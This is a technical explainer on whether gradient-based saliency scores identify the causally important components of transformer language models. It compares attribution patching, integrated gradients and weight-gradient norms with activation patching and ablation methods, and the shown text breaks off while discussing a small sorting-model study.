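# Whether gradient saliency identifies the causally important components of large transformer models

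## Components, gradient scores and interventions

Gradient saliency rates the parts of a neural network by how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in them. The ratings take little compute because they come from derivatives, which a computer can calculate for every part in a single pass. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have many parts to rate. GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, has 1,200 attention heads and about 307,000 neurons. Researchers often start from gradient ratings to find which parts produce a given behaviour, and engineers often use them to find which parts they can delete.

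A gradient score predicts how much a component matters. The direct test is to change the component, run the network again and look at the output. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) found only weak agreement between gradient scores and the results of such tests in small transformers trained to sort sequences of numbers, and left open whether pretrained language models such as GPT-2 or LLaMA behave the same way. Any answer depends heavily on which gradient score is used, because the term covers several formulas that measure different things.

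### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next in the way most later work does. Every token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

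Attention layers and MLP layers alternate. An attention layer moves information between positions using several attention heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over the positions it can attend to (the attention pattern), takes a weighted sum of vectors from those positions, and adds a transformed version of that sum to the stream. The head's query and key matrices determine the pattern, and its value and output matrices determine what it passes along. Elhage and colleagues point out that running each head separately and adding up the outputs is equivalent to the usual textbook presentation, in which a single large matrix multiplies the heads' stacked results. Each head's contribution is therefore one term in a sum, so it is reasonable to score or remove one head at a time.

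An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron", also known as a feed-forward network) works on each position separately. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives its output as $\sigma(x W_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$. The layer multiplies the stream $x$ by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. Each output of $\sigma$ is the activation of one neuron. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also train sparse autoencoders, add-on networks that express an activation as a combination of a few out of many learned features. Heads, MLP layers, neurons and learned features are all components, which are parts of the model that researchers can score or change separately.

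After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a final matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. To study one behaviour, a researcher has to reduce these tens of thousands of numbers to one, the output metric. For example, the sensible continuation of "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" is "Mary", and a common metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and much of the evidence on gradient scores comes from it.

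In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree. Components that raise the logits of both names equally don't affect it. It is also close to a linear function of the residual stream, so a component that adds 1 to the difference gets credit for 1 whatever the other components are doing. Probabilities lack this property, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes, so almost every small change has no effect on it and it has no usable gradient. Comparing a gradient score with a drop in accuracy therefore means comparing two different metrics, and a mismatch may come from the metrics rather than the gradients.

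### Activation patching

Activation patching measures what a component does by replacing its output with the one it produces on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with factual recall. The prompt "The Colosseum is in" should lead to "Rome", and the contrasting prompt "The Louvre is in" should lead to "Paris". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and stores its internal activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwriting one component's output with the stored value and letting all the later layers recompute. The logits for "Rome" and "Paris" show how far the answer has moved. Repeating this for each component shows where the model handles the identity of the landmark.

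In symbols, close to those of Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, let $M(x)$ be the output metric on prompt $x$, let $x'$ be the contrasting prompt, and let $n(x')$ be the activation of component $n$ on that prompt. The effect of patching $n$ is

$$I(n) = M\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - M(x),$$

the metric with the replacement minus the metric without it. Researchers usually average this over many prompt pairs, and take the absolute value if they care only about its size. The result is the measured effect, against which one can compare a gradient score.

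The contrasting prompt determines which components patching can detect. Patching between the Colosseum and Louvre prompts picks out components that track the landmark, whereas using the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the second prompt would pick out those that track the language. Components with the same activation on both prompts show no effect, even if the model's output depends on them. Ablation, the other common intervention, removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero, its average or another fixed value, and the choice of value can also change the measured effect.

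### Sensitivity and effect

A derivative is the change in an output per unit of change in one input, for very small changes. The gradient is the list of derivatives for all the inputs. An input here can be any number inside the network, whether a weight, which is fixed once training ends, or an activation, which changes with the prompt. Software computes gradients by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the start of the network. One backward pass gives the derivative for every weight and activation, and takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, the ordinary run from prompt to output.

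An input with a large slope can still contribute little to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a model of two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $C$ is the capital after ten years. Judged by slope, the second investment looks about ten times as important. But if the investor put 1,000 dollars into the first and 10 into the second, the first accounts for 1,050 dollars of the final capital and the second for 100. The slopes, which Ancona and colleagues call local scores, are useful for deciding where to put the next dollar. Explaining where the final capital came from requires the products of slope and amount, which they call global scores.

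Interventions measure importance, while a bare gradient measures sensitivity. In *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?*, Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024) object to treating the two as the same. They argue that gradients give sensitivity by definition, and in their experiments gradients did not always find the features that mattered to a model's prediction.

There is a standard way to get from a slope to an estimated effect, which is to multiply it by a change. If an activation moves from $a$ to $a + \delta$, then

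$$F(a+\delta) - F(a) \approx \nabla F(a)^{\top}\delta,$$

with an error that, for a smooth function, shrinks like the square of the change as $\delta$ gets small. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, and it makes the various gradient scores fairly easy to tell apart. They differ in what they differentiate with respect to (weights, activations or an artificial switch), in whether they multiply by a change at all, and in which change that is.

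### Four gradient scores

**Weight-gradient norm.** Ye scores component $i$ by the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights $W_i$. The loss, written $\mathcal{L}$, is the error measure that training reduces. The formula is

$$G_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_i}}\,\big\lVert \nabla_{W_i}\mathcal{L}_b \big\rVert_F .$$

The double bars with the subscript $F$ denote the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The score averages this over $B = 50$ batches of examples. Dividing by the square root of $N_i$, the number of weights in the component, stops an MLP layer with 128 by 512 matrices from outscoring a head with 128 by 32 matrices merely because it is bigger. The result is the root-mean-square slope per weight. Ye uses only the value and output matrices from each head, so the score leaves out the weights that determine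 where the head attends.

$G_i$ is large where a small change to the weights could change the loss a lot. The norm discards the gradient's sign and direction, and the formula doesn't specify a change in the weights, so $G_i$ doesn't estimate the effect of any particular change. Ye acknowledges that gradient magnitude measures sensitivity to parameter changes and not direct contribution to the output, but tests it because people who prune networks rely on it.

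Multiplying a weight gradient by a change in the weights gives an estimate of that change's effect. For each component, *Weight Patching* (2026) multiplies the gradient by the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the base model's. This estimates the effect of giving the base model that one component's fine-tuned weights, and it can rank components differently from the gradient's norm.

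**The gradient of a head's on/off mask.** Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiply each head's output by a mask variable $\xi_h$, which is 1 in the normal model and 0 when the head is off. Their score is the average size of the slope of the loss with respect to that variable:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\, \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right| .$$

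Here $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output on example $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over examples. The second form follows from the chain rule, because the mask multiplies the head's whole output. Switching the head off changes $\xi_h$ by $-1$, so the quantity between the bars is, apart from its sign, the first-order estimate of how zeroing the head would change the loss. Unlike the weight-gradient norm, this score therefore corresponds to a specific intervention.

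Michel and colleagues found it crucial to take the absolute value before averaging. Otherwise, a head with large effects can score near zero because it helps on some examples and hurts on others. They also rescale the scores within each layer, which removes differences in overall size between early and late layers. Work on image classifiers has long used the product of a gradient and the variable it is taken with respect to, under the name "gradient × input". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of such methods, notes that these products add up to the full change in the output only when the function is linear.

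**Attribution patching.** The mask gradient estimates the effect of taking an activation all the way to zero. Attribution patching puts in the change that activation patching would actually make:

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial M(x)}{\partial n}.$$

The gradient is taken at the current activation $n(x)$. A head's output is a vector, so in practice one subtracts the two vectors, multiplies the difference by the gradient entry by entry, and sums. The score estimates the same $I(n)$ that activation patching measures, with the same component, prompts and metric. This makes it unusually easy to test, because one can compare it with the measured effect number by number, in the same units. A weight-gradient norm has no unit in common with the measured effect, so one can compare only their rankings. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026)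 compares the estimate with the exact effect number by number. The exact effect comes from changing one component's value on the first prompt all the way to its value on the second, while the estimate uses the slope at the start of that step.

**Integrated gradients.** A slope at the start of a step may be a poor guide to the rest of it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, average the slope along the whole way from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

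$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The motivating example for integrated gradients is a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat after that. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, but the gradient at the input is zero, so a plain gradient score assigns $x$ a score of zero. Along the path from the baseline to the input, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, which matches the change in output.

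The scores from integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a sum over points on the path approximates the integral, and they report needing between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations.

Completeness is easy to overinterpret when the inputs are components of a transformer. If one component moves alone from its old activation to its new one, its score equals the patching effect, apart from the error of approximating the integral with a sum. If all the components move together, completeness guarantees only that their scores sum to the total change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues mention the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, but resetting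 $x_2$ alone to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0. The path a study averaged over therefore matters, and the term "integrated gradients" does not specify it.

### A linear example

A model with a single component might have the metric $M = w \cdot a$, where $w$ is a weight and $a$ is an activation. If $w = 2$ and the activation is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the contrasting prompt, patching in the second activation changes the metric from 6 to 2.

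| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching (measured) | 2·1 − 2·3 | −4 |
| Attribution patching | (1 − 3)·2 | −4 |
| Integrated gradients, from 3 to 1 | (1 − 3)·(average slope of 2) | −4 |
| Zero ablation (measured) | 2·0 − 2·3 | −6 |
| Mask gradient | 3·2 | 6 |
| Weight gradient | ∂M/∂w = a | 3 |

Attribution patching is exact here because the model is linear. The mask gradient exactly matches the size of the effect of a different intervention, zero ablation. The weight gradient of 3 is also correct, but it measures the effect of changing $w$ (raising $w$ by 0.01 would raise $M$ by 0.03), and the patching experiment does not change $w$.

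With a second component, weight gradients and patching can rank the components in opposite orders. Let $M = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2$, where the first component is unchanged and the second has a weight of 10 and an activation that moves from 1 to 0. The second component's weight gradient is 1 and its patching effect is −10. Weight gradients therefore rank the first component higher (3 against 1), while patching ranks the second higher (10 against 4 in magnitude). This happens even though the model has no curvature and no interaction between its parts, so attribution patching makes no error.

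So a mismatch between weight-gradient norms and intervention results does not by itself show that linear approximation has failed, and evidence against the norm is not necessarily evidence against attribution patching. Attribution patching has its own errors in real transformers because they are nonlinear. For example, it relies on a single slope, which misses curvature.

### Why anyone uses gradients

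Activation patching is more trustworthy than gradient scores, and in a small enough model there is little reason to use them instead. But patching needs a separate forward pass for every component. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions, one for each neuron at each token, for a single 1,024-token prompt in DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B. At a thousand forward passes a second, which would be very fast for a model of that size, a full sweep for one pair of prompts would take about a month, and a stable average needs many pairs.

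Attribution patching needs two forward passes, one on each prompt, and one backward pass. These three passes provide every activation difference and every gradient, and computing the scores from them takes only multiplication and addition. Scoring a billion neurons takes about the same amount of compute as scoring twelve layers.

The idea of using it on language models in this way comes from Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of an unfinished project at the AI company Anthropic. Nanda estimates that for GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, a 30,000-fold speedup. Nanda concedes that such comparisons are a bit unfair, because a sensible experimenter would patch whole layers first and split up only those that matter, which avoids most of the 120,000 passes. But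 this coarse-to-fine search still takes far more runs than attribution patching, and it can miss a layer in which two strong components offset each other.

Other scores require an intermediate amount of computation. The mask gradient takes one forward and one backward pass per batch of examples. Integrated gradients repeat the backward pass at each point on the path. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) tests corrections to attribution patching that account for curvature, and reports that each needs at least two backward passes, compared with one for attribution patching itself.

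Researchers still use attribution patching to save compute. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) pairs each arithmetic problem with a copy that has a sign flipped. Its metric is the log-probability of the model's answer to the original problem minus that of its answer to the flipped one, rescaled to be 1 on the original and 0 on the flipped version. The study uses attribution patching to score every MLP unit in every layer at the last prompt position, on the grounds that patching the units one by one is intractable for large models.

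Nanda argues that the approximation should work when the two prompts differ in only one detail, because most activations should then barely change between them, and a gradient predicts the effect of a small change fairly well. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the approximation worked for the outputs of attention heads, for their queries, keys and values, and for most whole layers. It failed for the residual stream and for the first MLP layer. The residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far, so replacing it at some position is not a small change.

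Linearity also makes gradient scores additive within a layer, unlike patching scores. The score of an attention layer is exactly the sum of its heads' scores, and the score of an MLP layer is the sum of its neurons' scores. Adding scores across layers would count some of the same effect twice because, for example, a head in layer 7 acts partly through heads in layer 8.

Nanda presented attribution patching as a "useful but flawed exploratory technique" for generating hypotheses that more rigorous methods then test, not as a replacement for intervening. Heimersheim and Nanda also distinguish exploratory patching, which sweeps over components one at a time to see what might be involved, from confirmatory patching, which changes many components together to check a specific claim about them. Attribution patching is exploratory. In its simplest use, the researcher then actually patches the components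 with the largest estimates. Kramár and colleagues made this a fixed procedure that patches components in descending order of estimated size and keeps the measured values.

When gradient scores are used only to choose which components to test by intervention, they need not be as accurate as critics sometimes assume. Their sizes and exact order can be wrong as long as the components that matter rank near the top. Overestimates waste a few forward passes. Underestimates are the greater danger, as Nanda also says, because a component whose score is wrongly close to zero is never tested, and testing the top-ranked components will not reveal the error.

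## How much the measured effect depends on the intervention

Interventions are the standard for judging gradient scores, but different interventions on the same component can give very different results. These differences come mainly from the choice of intervention, not from chance variation between prompts. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, zeroed each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small on a word-copying task and found that the heads' order was almost the same on two separate halves of the prompts. The rank correlation was 0.974, where 1 means identical orderings and about 0 means unrelated ones.

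A small bug can change the measured effect of removing a head. GPT-2's code multiplies the stacked results of a layer's heads by a single matrix, so removing a head means zeroing its slice before that multiplication. Huang found existing code that zeroed a slice of the same size after the multiplication, which had already mixed the heads together. Across heads, the effects from the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Any gradient score would look worthless if judged against the faulty version. Defensible choices can also change the results a lot.

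### What replaces the activation

| Intervention | Replacement value | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Loss of everything the component contributes, including any part that is the same on every prompt |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a set of prompts | Loss of whatever varies within that set |
| Resample ablation | Its value on another prompt, drawn at random from the set | The same loss, plus the effect of information from the wrong prompt |
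| Activation patching | Its value on a chosen contrasting prompt | The effect of the particular difference between the two prompts |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that disturbs the model's predictions least | The smallest possible damage when the component carries no information about the prompt |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over a reference set and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. In the earlier linear example, where $M = 2a$ and $a = 3$, zero ablation changed $M$ by −6 and patching changed it by −4. If the average activation is 2.5, mean ablation changes $M$ by −1. The gradient predicts all three effects exactly. They differ only because each intervention changes the activation by a different amount.

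The effect of mean ablation also depends on which prompts are averaged. Every IOI prompt calls for a name, so a component that makes names in general more likely has about the same effect on all of them. Averaging over IOI prompts therefore preserves its contribution, while averaging over ordinary web text would remove much of it. For this reason, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, treat the ablation as part of the task definition. They recommend zero ablation for studies that include how the model predicts that the next word is a name, and mean ablation for studies of only how it chooses between the names.

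### Zero ablation and unfamiliar states

An attention head almost never outputs a vector of zeros during training. The weights in later layers were trained with the head's average output present in the residual stream, much like a constant added to every input. Zeroing the head removes that constant, so later heads and neurons can receive inputs unlike any they were trained to handle. The model's output may then get worse for reasons that have little to do with the information the head supplies.

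Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish "deletion", the loss of information about the prompt, from "spoofing", the harm that the replacement value does. A replacement can lead the model to treat the prompt as a different prompt. It can also contradict what other components carry, which creates a combination that never arose in training. Li and Janson want to measure deletion alone, so they replace the activation of component $n$ with the constant that does the least harm:

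$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, D\big(P(x \mid n \leftarrow a),\; P(x)\big).$$

Here $P(x)$ is the model's prediction on prompt $x$, and $D$ measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from $P(x)$. Li and Janson find $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than $a^*$. Resample ablation, for example, picks its replacement at random, so its expected damage is an average over many constants, none of which does less damage than $a^*$. Since zero, mean and resample ablation remove the same information as optimal ablation, they attribute any extra damage to spoofing.

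On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the extra damage made up most of the total. For the median component (heads and MLP layers), optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. The choice of method also changed the ranking of the components. Li and Janson compared each method with patching from prompts in which random names replaced the original ones, and found rank correlations of 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resample ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation. Optimal ablation can still cause spoofing, because every available constant may carry some information. It also requires a separate optimisation for each component.

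Zero and mean ablation can even give effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, a sparse autoencoder at layer 12 learned a feature that activates on the second occurrence of a recently repeated word. The test sequences had the form A B … A, after which the model should predict B. Setting the output of head 3 in that layer to zero cut the feature's activation by 57%, compared with 19% for head 0 and 12% for head 6, which suggested that head 3 was the source of the feature. Replacing head 3's output with its mean over the test sequences instead raised the activation by 7%. Under mean ablation, no head in the layer changed the activation by more than about 14%.

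The zero-ablation and mean-ablation results are both compatible with head 3 making a large, nearly constant contribution to the feature on these sequences. Every test sequence contained a repeat. If head 3 contributes roughly the same information about the repeat on all of them, its mean may contain that information too, and mean ablation would leave it in place. Patching from sequences without a repeat would help show whether this is the case or whether the zero-ablation effect was an artifact. The percentages also come from a single run on one layer. Another feature in that layer fell by about 30% under both zero and mean ablation of head 6.

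Zero and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the top five heads for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from Llama-3.1-8B. Performance dropped by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation, a gap smaller than the variation between random subsamples of the problems. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used zero ablation on circuits in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, and their conclusions held when they repeated the work with mean ablation. However, the mean ablations in *Thinking Sparks!* often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. These experiments all removed groups of components. Both ablations can show that a group matters and still rank hundreds of individual heads differently, and tests of gradient scores usually compare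 rankings.

### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Activation patching can run in two directions, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising and denoising. Noising inserts an activation from the contrasting, "corrupted" prompt into a run on the original, "clean" prompt. If the behaviour breaks, the component was necessary for it. Denoising inserts the clean activation into a run on the corrupted prompt. If the behaviour returns, that activation was sufficient to restore it.

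Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that the two directions can identify different components. In their example, two components, A and B, feed an output that requires both of them (AND) or at least one of them (OR). The AND output is $ab$ and the OR output is $a + b - ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the corresponding component has its clean value and 0 if it has its corrupted value.

| Output | Corrupting A in the clean run | Restoring A in the corrupted run |
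|---|---|---|
| AND: $ab$ | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR: $a+b-ab$ | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Noising misses A in the OR gate because B is enough on its own. Denoising misses A in the AND gate because B is still corrupted. Real transformers contain OR-like structures, such as when backup heads compensate for a missing head.

Attribution patching reproduces all four cases in this table exactly, as long as it takes the gradient in the run that the patch alters. For the AND gate, the slope of $ab$ with respect to $a$ is $b$, which is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. For the OR gate, the slope is $1-b$, which is 0 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run. A gradient taken in the clean run is correct for that run, but it would disagree with denoising for both gates because denoising alters the corrupted run.

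### How the corruption and the metric change the result

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting a prompt before restoring components one by one or in small groups. One adds strong random noise to the vectors of the key tokens. The other swaps those tokens for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

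In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP layers five at a time gave a clear peak around layer 16 when the prompt was corrupted with noise, but hardly any peak when it was corrupted with token swaps. Earlier work had used the peak under noise to argue that early-middle MLP layers recall facts. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token swaps. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), though, token swaps gave the sharper peak, by up to a factor of four. On a task in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a range of years with a later year, the two methods picked out mostly different attention heads.

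Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal computation in addition to removing information. Their evidence comes from the IOI heads that copy the right name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads give the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. A token swap preserves this pattern but exchanges the roles of the two names, whereas noise splits the attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that direct the name-copying heads' attention recovered the whole logit difference after a token swap, but about half after noise.

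The result also depends on which token is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, they detected at most one of the three main name-copying heads. When they corrupted the first mentions of both names, most combinations of method and metric detected all three, but they missed the heads that steer those three. This fits the view in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), that the contrasting prompt largely defines the task. If the contrasting prompt replaces one of the original names with a random one, the experiment measures how the model comes to prefer the right name to a random one.

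Zhang and Nanda also changed the output metric. With token swaps in the factual-recall experiment, the effects at the last token of the subject were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In the IOI experiment, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 after the token swap, so no patch could lower the average by more than 0.03. A head counted as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean, which meant about −0.027 on the negative side. One head known to suppress the right name scored −0.022 and was not detected using probability, but it was detected using the logit difference.

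Accuracy has similar limits. GPT-2 Small got none of Huang's addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, though one could still change the log-probability of the right answer.

Zhang and Nanda recommend token swaps because both prompts are then ordinary text. Mueller and colleagues cite a related argument for patching, that it only gives components values they would actually take. Each value is natural on its own, but the combination can still be unnatural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both natural, but a patch that takes one coordinate from each can produce $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre and outside the disc. Grant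 and colleagues also found that three common intervention methods shift activations away from their natural distribution in practice. Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but a problem if it triggers computations that natural inputs never trigger. Patching between similar prompts should make harmful shifts less likely than zeroing does, but does not rule them out.

### Circuit faithfulness scores

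Researchers face the same choices when they test a circuit, a subset of components and connections that supposedly produces a behaviour. Circuit faithfulness is how much of the behaviour remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues found that no two of seven earlier studies used the same ablation method.

Re-testing the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 Small showed that its score depended on the ablation method. The original test used mean ablation on whole heads, distinguished between token positions, and recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Using resample ablation instead of mean ablation lowered it, as did ablating at every token position. Averaging the percentages for each prompt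 gave much higher scores than calculating one percentage from the averaged logit differences. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

Resampling can also push the model towards a particular wrong answer. When Pythia-2.8B had to recall which of three sports an athlete plays, mean ablation of the whole model left accuracy at roughly 33%, the level of random guessing. Resampling reduced accuracy to 0% because the replacement values came from athletes who play a different sport.

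Miller and colleagues also show how the choice of standard can make a gradient method look bad. They used tiny transformers from Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, so the correct circuit follows from the program. One program outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its compiled model uses a connection that carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. The connection counts as necessary under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with identical information.

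Conmy and colleagues defined the correct circuits by zero ablation, but the three search methods they tested, including a first-order gradient score, used or approximated resampling. None of the three fully recovered the circuits. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits by resampling, and adapted the gradient score and one other method to rate connections instead of whole components. All three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly. Compiled models this small are an easy case for a linear approximation, but the original test still penalized the search methods for a mismatch between interventions that the experimenters had introduced.

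### Which disagreements come from the gradient

Let $\hat I$ be the attribution patching estimate, $I$ the effect of the patch that it approximates, and $E$ the effect of some other intervention, such as zero ablation. Then

$$\hat I - E = (\hat I - I) + (I - E).$$

The gradient estimate has an error of $\hat I - I$. The difference $I - E$ comes from using two different interventions, so it would remain even if the gradient estimate were perfect. In the linear example, attribution patching gives −4 and zero ablation gives −6, and the whole gap of 2 comes from the choice of intervention.

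Comparing attribution patching with zero ablation therefore tests both how well the gradient estimates patching effects and how well patching effects agree with zero ablation. By Li and Janson's figures, even a perfect estimate of patching effects on IOI would have had a rank correlation of only 0.590 with zero ablation, given their component set and measure of damage. If a similar study found a correlation of 0.6 between attribution patching and zero ablation, that would not be evidence that the gradient estimates patching effects poorly.

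Li and Subramani chose components by attribution patching with integrated gradients, then zeroed them all together. For most of their tasks, this reduced accuracy more than zeroing a random set of the same size and composition, which is some evidence in favor of the gradient score. For their Boolean logic task, the extra reduction was small. The zero-ablation result alone can't show whether the gradient score identified the wrong components or whether zeroing them all was a poor test of the right ones.

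A test of the gradient alone has to use the same components, prompts, direction and metric as the score. This means running the actual patch for attribution patching, or zeroing the head and measuring the loss for the mask gradient. A researcher who prefers mean ablation can multiply the gradient by the mean activation minus the current one, then compare that estimate with the measured effect of the ablation. In a single-component test, any remaining mismatch is an error of the gradient method, caused by the slope changing between the old value and the new one.

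Comparing a score with an intervention it doesn't match is still useful in practice. An engineer who plans to delete heads needs a score that predicts the effect of deletion, and a score that fails to do so doesn't help, whatever the reason. The weight-gradient norm is harder to test fairly because no intervention matches it. A low correlation with the effects of one kind of ablation could be partly due to the choice of ablation. A correlation that stays low across several interventions is much better evidence that sensitivity to the weights is a poor guide to a component's effect.

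## The mismatch found in small models trained to sort and reverse

Ye compared the weight-gradient norm with mean and zero ablation in small transformers that reverse or sort lists of numbers. The norm ranked components fairly well on reversal and poorly on sorting. Both ablations gave this result, so the choice of replacement value probably doesn't explain it. Ye has weaker evidence for the explanation that redundant components make the gradient misleading.

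### The experiment

Each model has four layers, each with four attention heads and an MLP, which makes 20 components. A model reads a list of whole numbers from 1 to 99 and has to write it out backwards or in sorted order. Ye trained ten models per task, each from a different random seed, on lists of 3 to 7 numbers and tested them on lists of 8 to 11. An answer counted as correct only if every number was right. Ye dropped one reversal model because its accuracy was outside the usable range at every longer length.

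The usable range was 20% to 75%. Ye reasons that a model below this range has not learned to handle that length, and that above it the effects of single components are too small to measure reliably. The gradients, average activations and accuracy drops all come from the longer lists, so the study is about which components help a model generalize beyond its training data. Most circuit research instead uses prompts the model handles well.

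The measured effect of a component was the drop in accuracy when its output was replaced by its mean output (mean ablation) or by zeros (zero ablation). On reversal, the rank correlation between the norm and the measured effect averaged 0.72 under mean ablation and 0.73 under zero ablation. On sorting, the averages were 0.27 and 0.34. Under mean ablation, the correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.82 across the nine reversal models and from −0.18 to 0.64 across the ten sorting models.

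The norm carried some information on the sorting task, where the correlation was positive in eight of the ten models. Ye describes the gradient in the model at −0.18 as "actively inversely predictive", which is too strong a claim for 20 components. Correlations between unrelated rankings of 20 items vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23, so only values beyond about ±0.45 would be unusual at the 5% level. Three of the sorting models have correlations above 0.45, and none has a correlation below −0.45.

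Ye also reports a preliminary check with activation patching on one model, where the correlation was −0.445. This is more striking but still at the edge of what chance would produce. Ye doesn't specify the contrasting inputs or which run the patch altered, and both could affect the result.

### Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats

To see where the two rankings differ, Ye numbers the components from 1 to 20 on each measure, with 20 for the largest value, and subtracts:

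$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{Rank}(G_i) - \mathrm{Rank}(C_i),$$

where $G_i$ is the weight-gradient norm and $C_i$ is the measured effect. A component is a "Hidden Hero" if $\Delta_i \le -6$ and a "Gradient Bloat" if $\Delta_i \ge 6$. The rest are "Aligned". Ye describes Heroes as causally essential and Bloats as having negligible impact, but the definitions require only a gap between the ranks. A component ranked 1st by gradient and 7th by measured effect is a Hero, even though 13 of the other components have larger effects.

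Any imperfect score will produce some Heroes and some Bloats. If random numbers replaced the gradient norms, a model with 20 components would have about five of each on average. The sorting models had slightly fewer. Among their attention heads, Ye counted 31 Heroes and 35 Bloats over ten models, or about three of each per model. Random scores would give about four of each among 16 heads.

The locations are more informative than the numbers. Each row below covers 40 heads, four from each of the ten sorting models.

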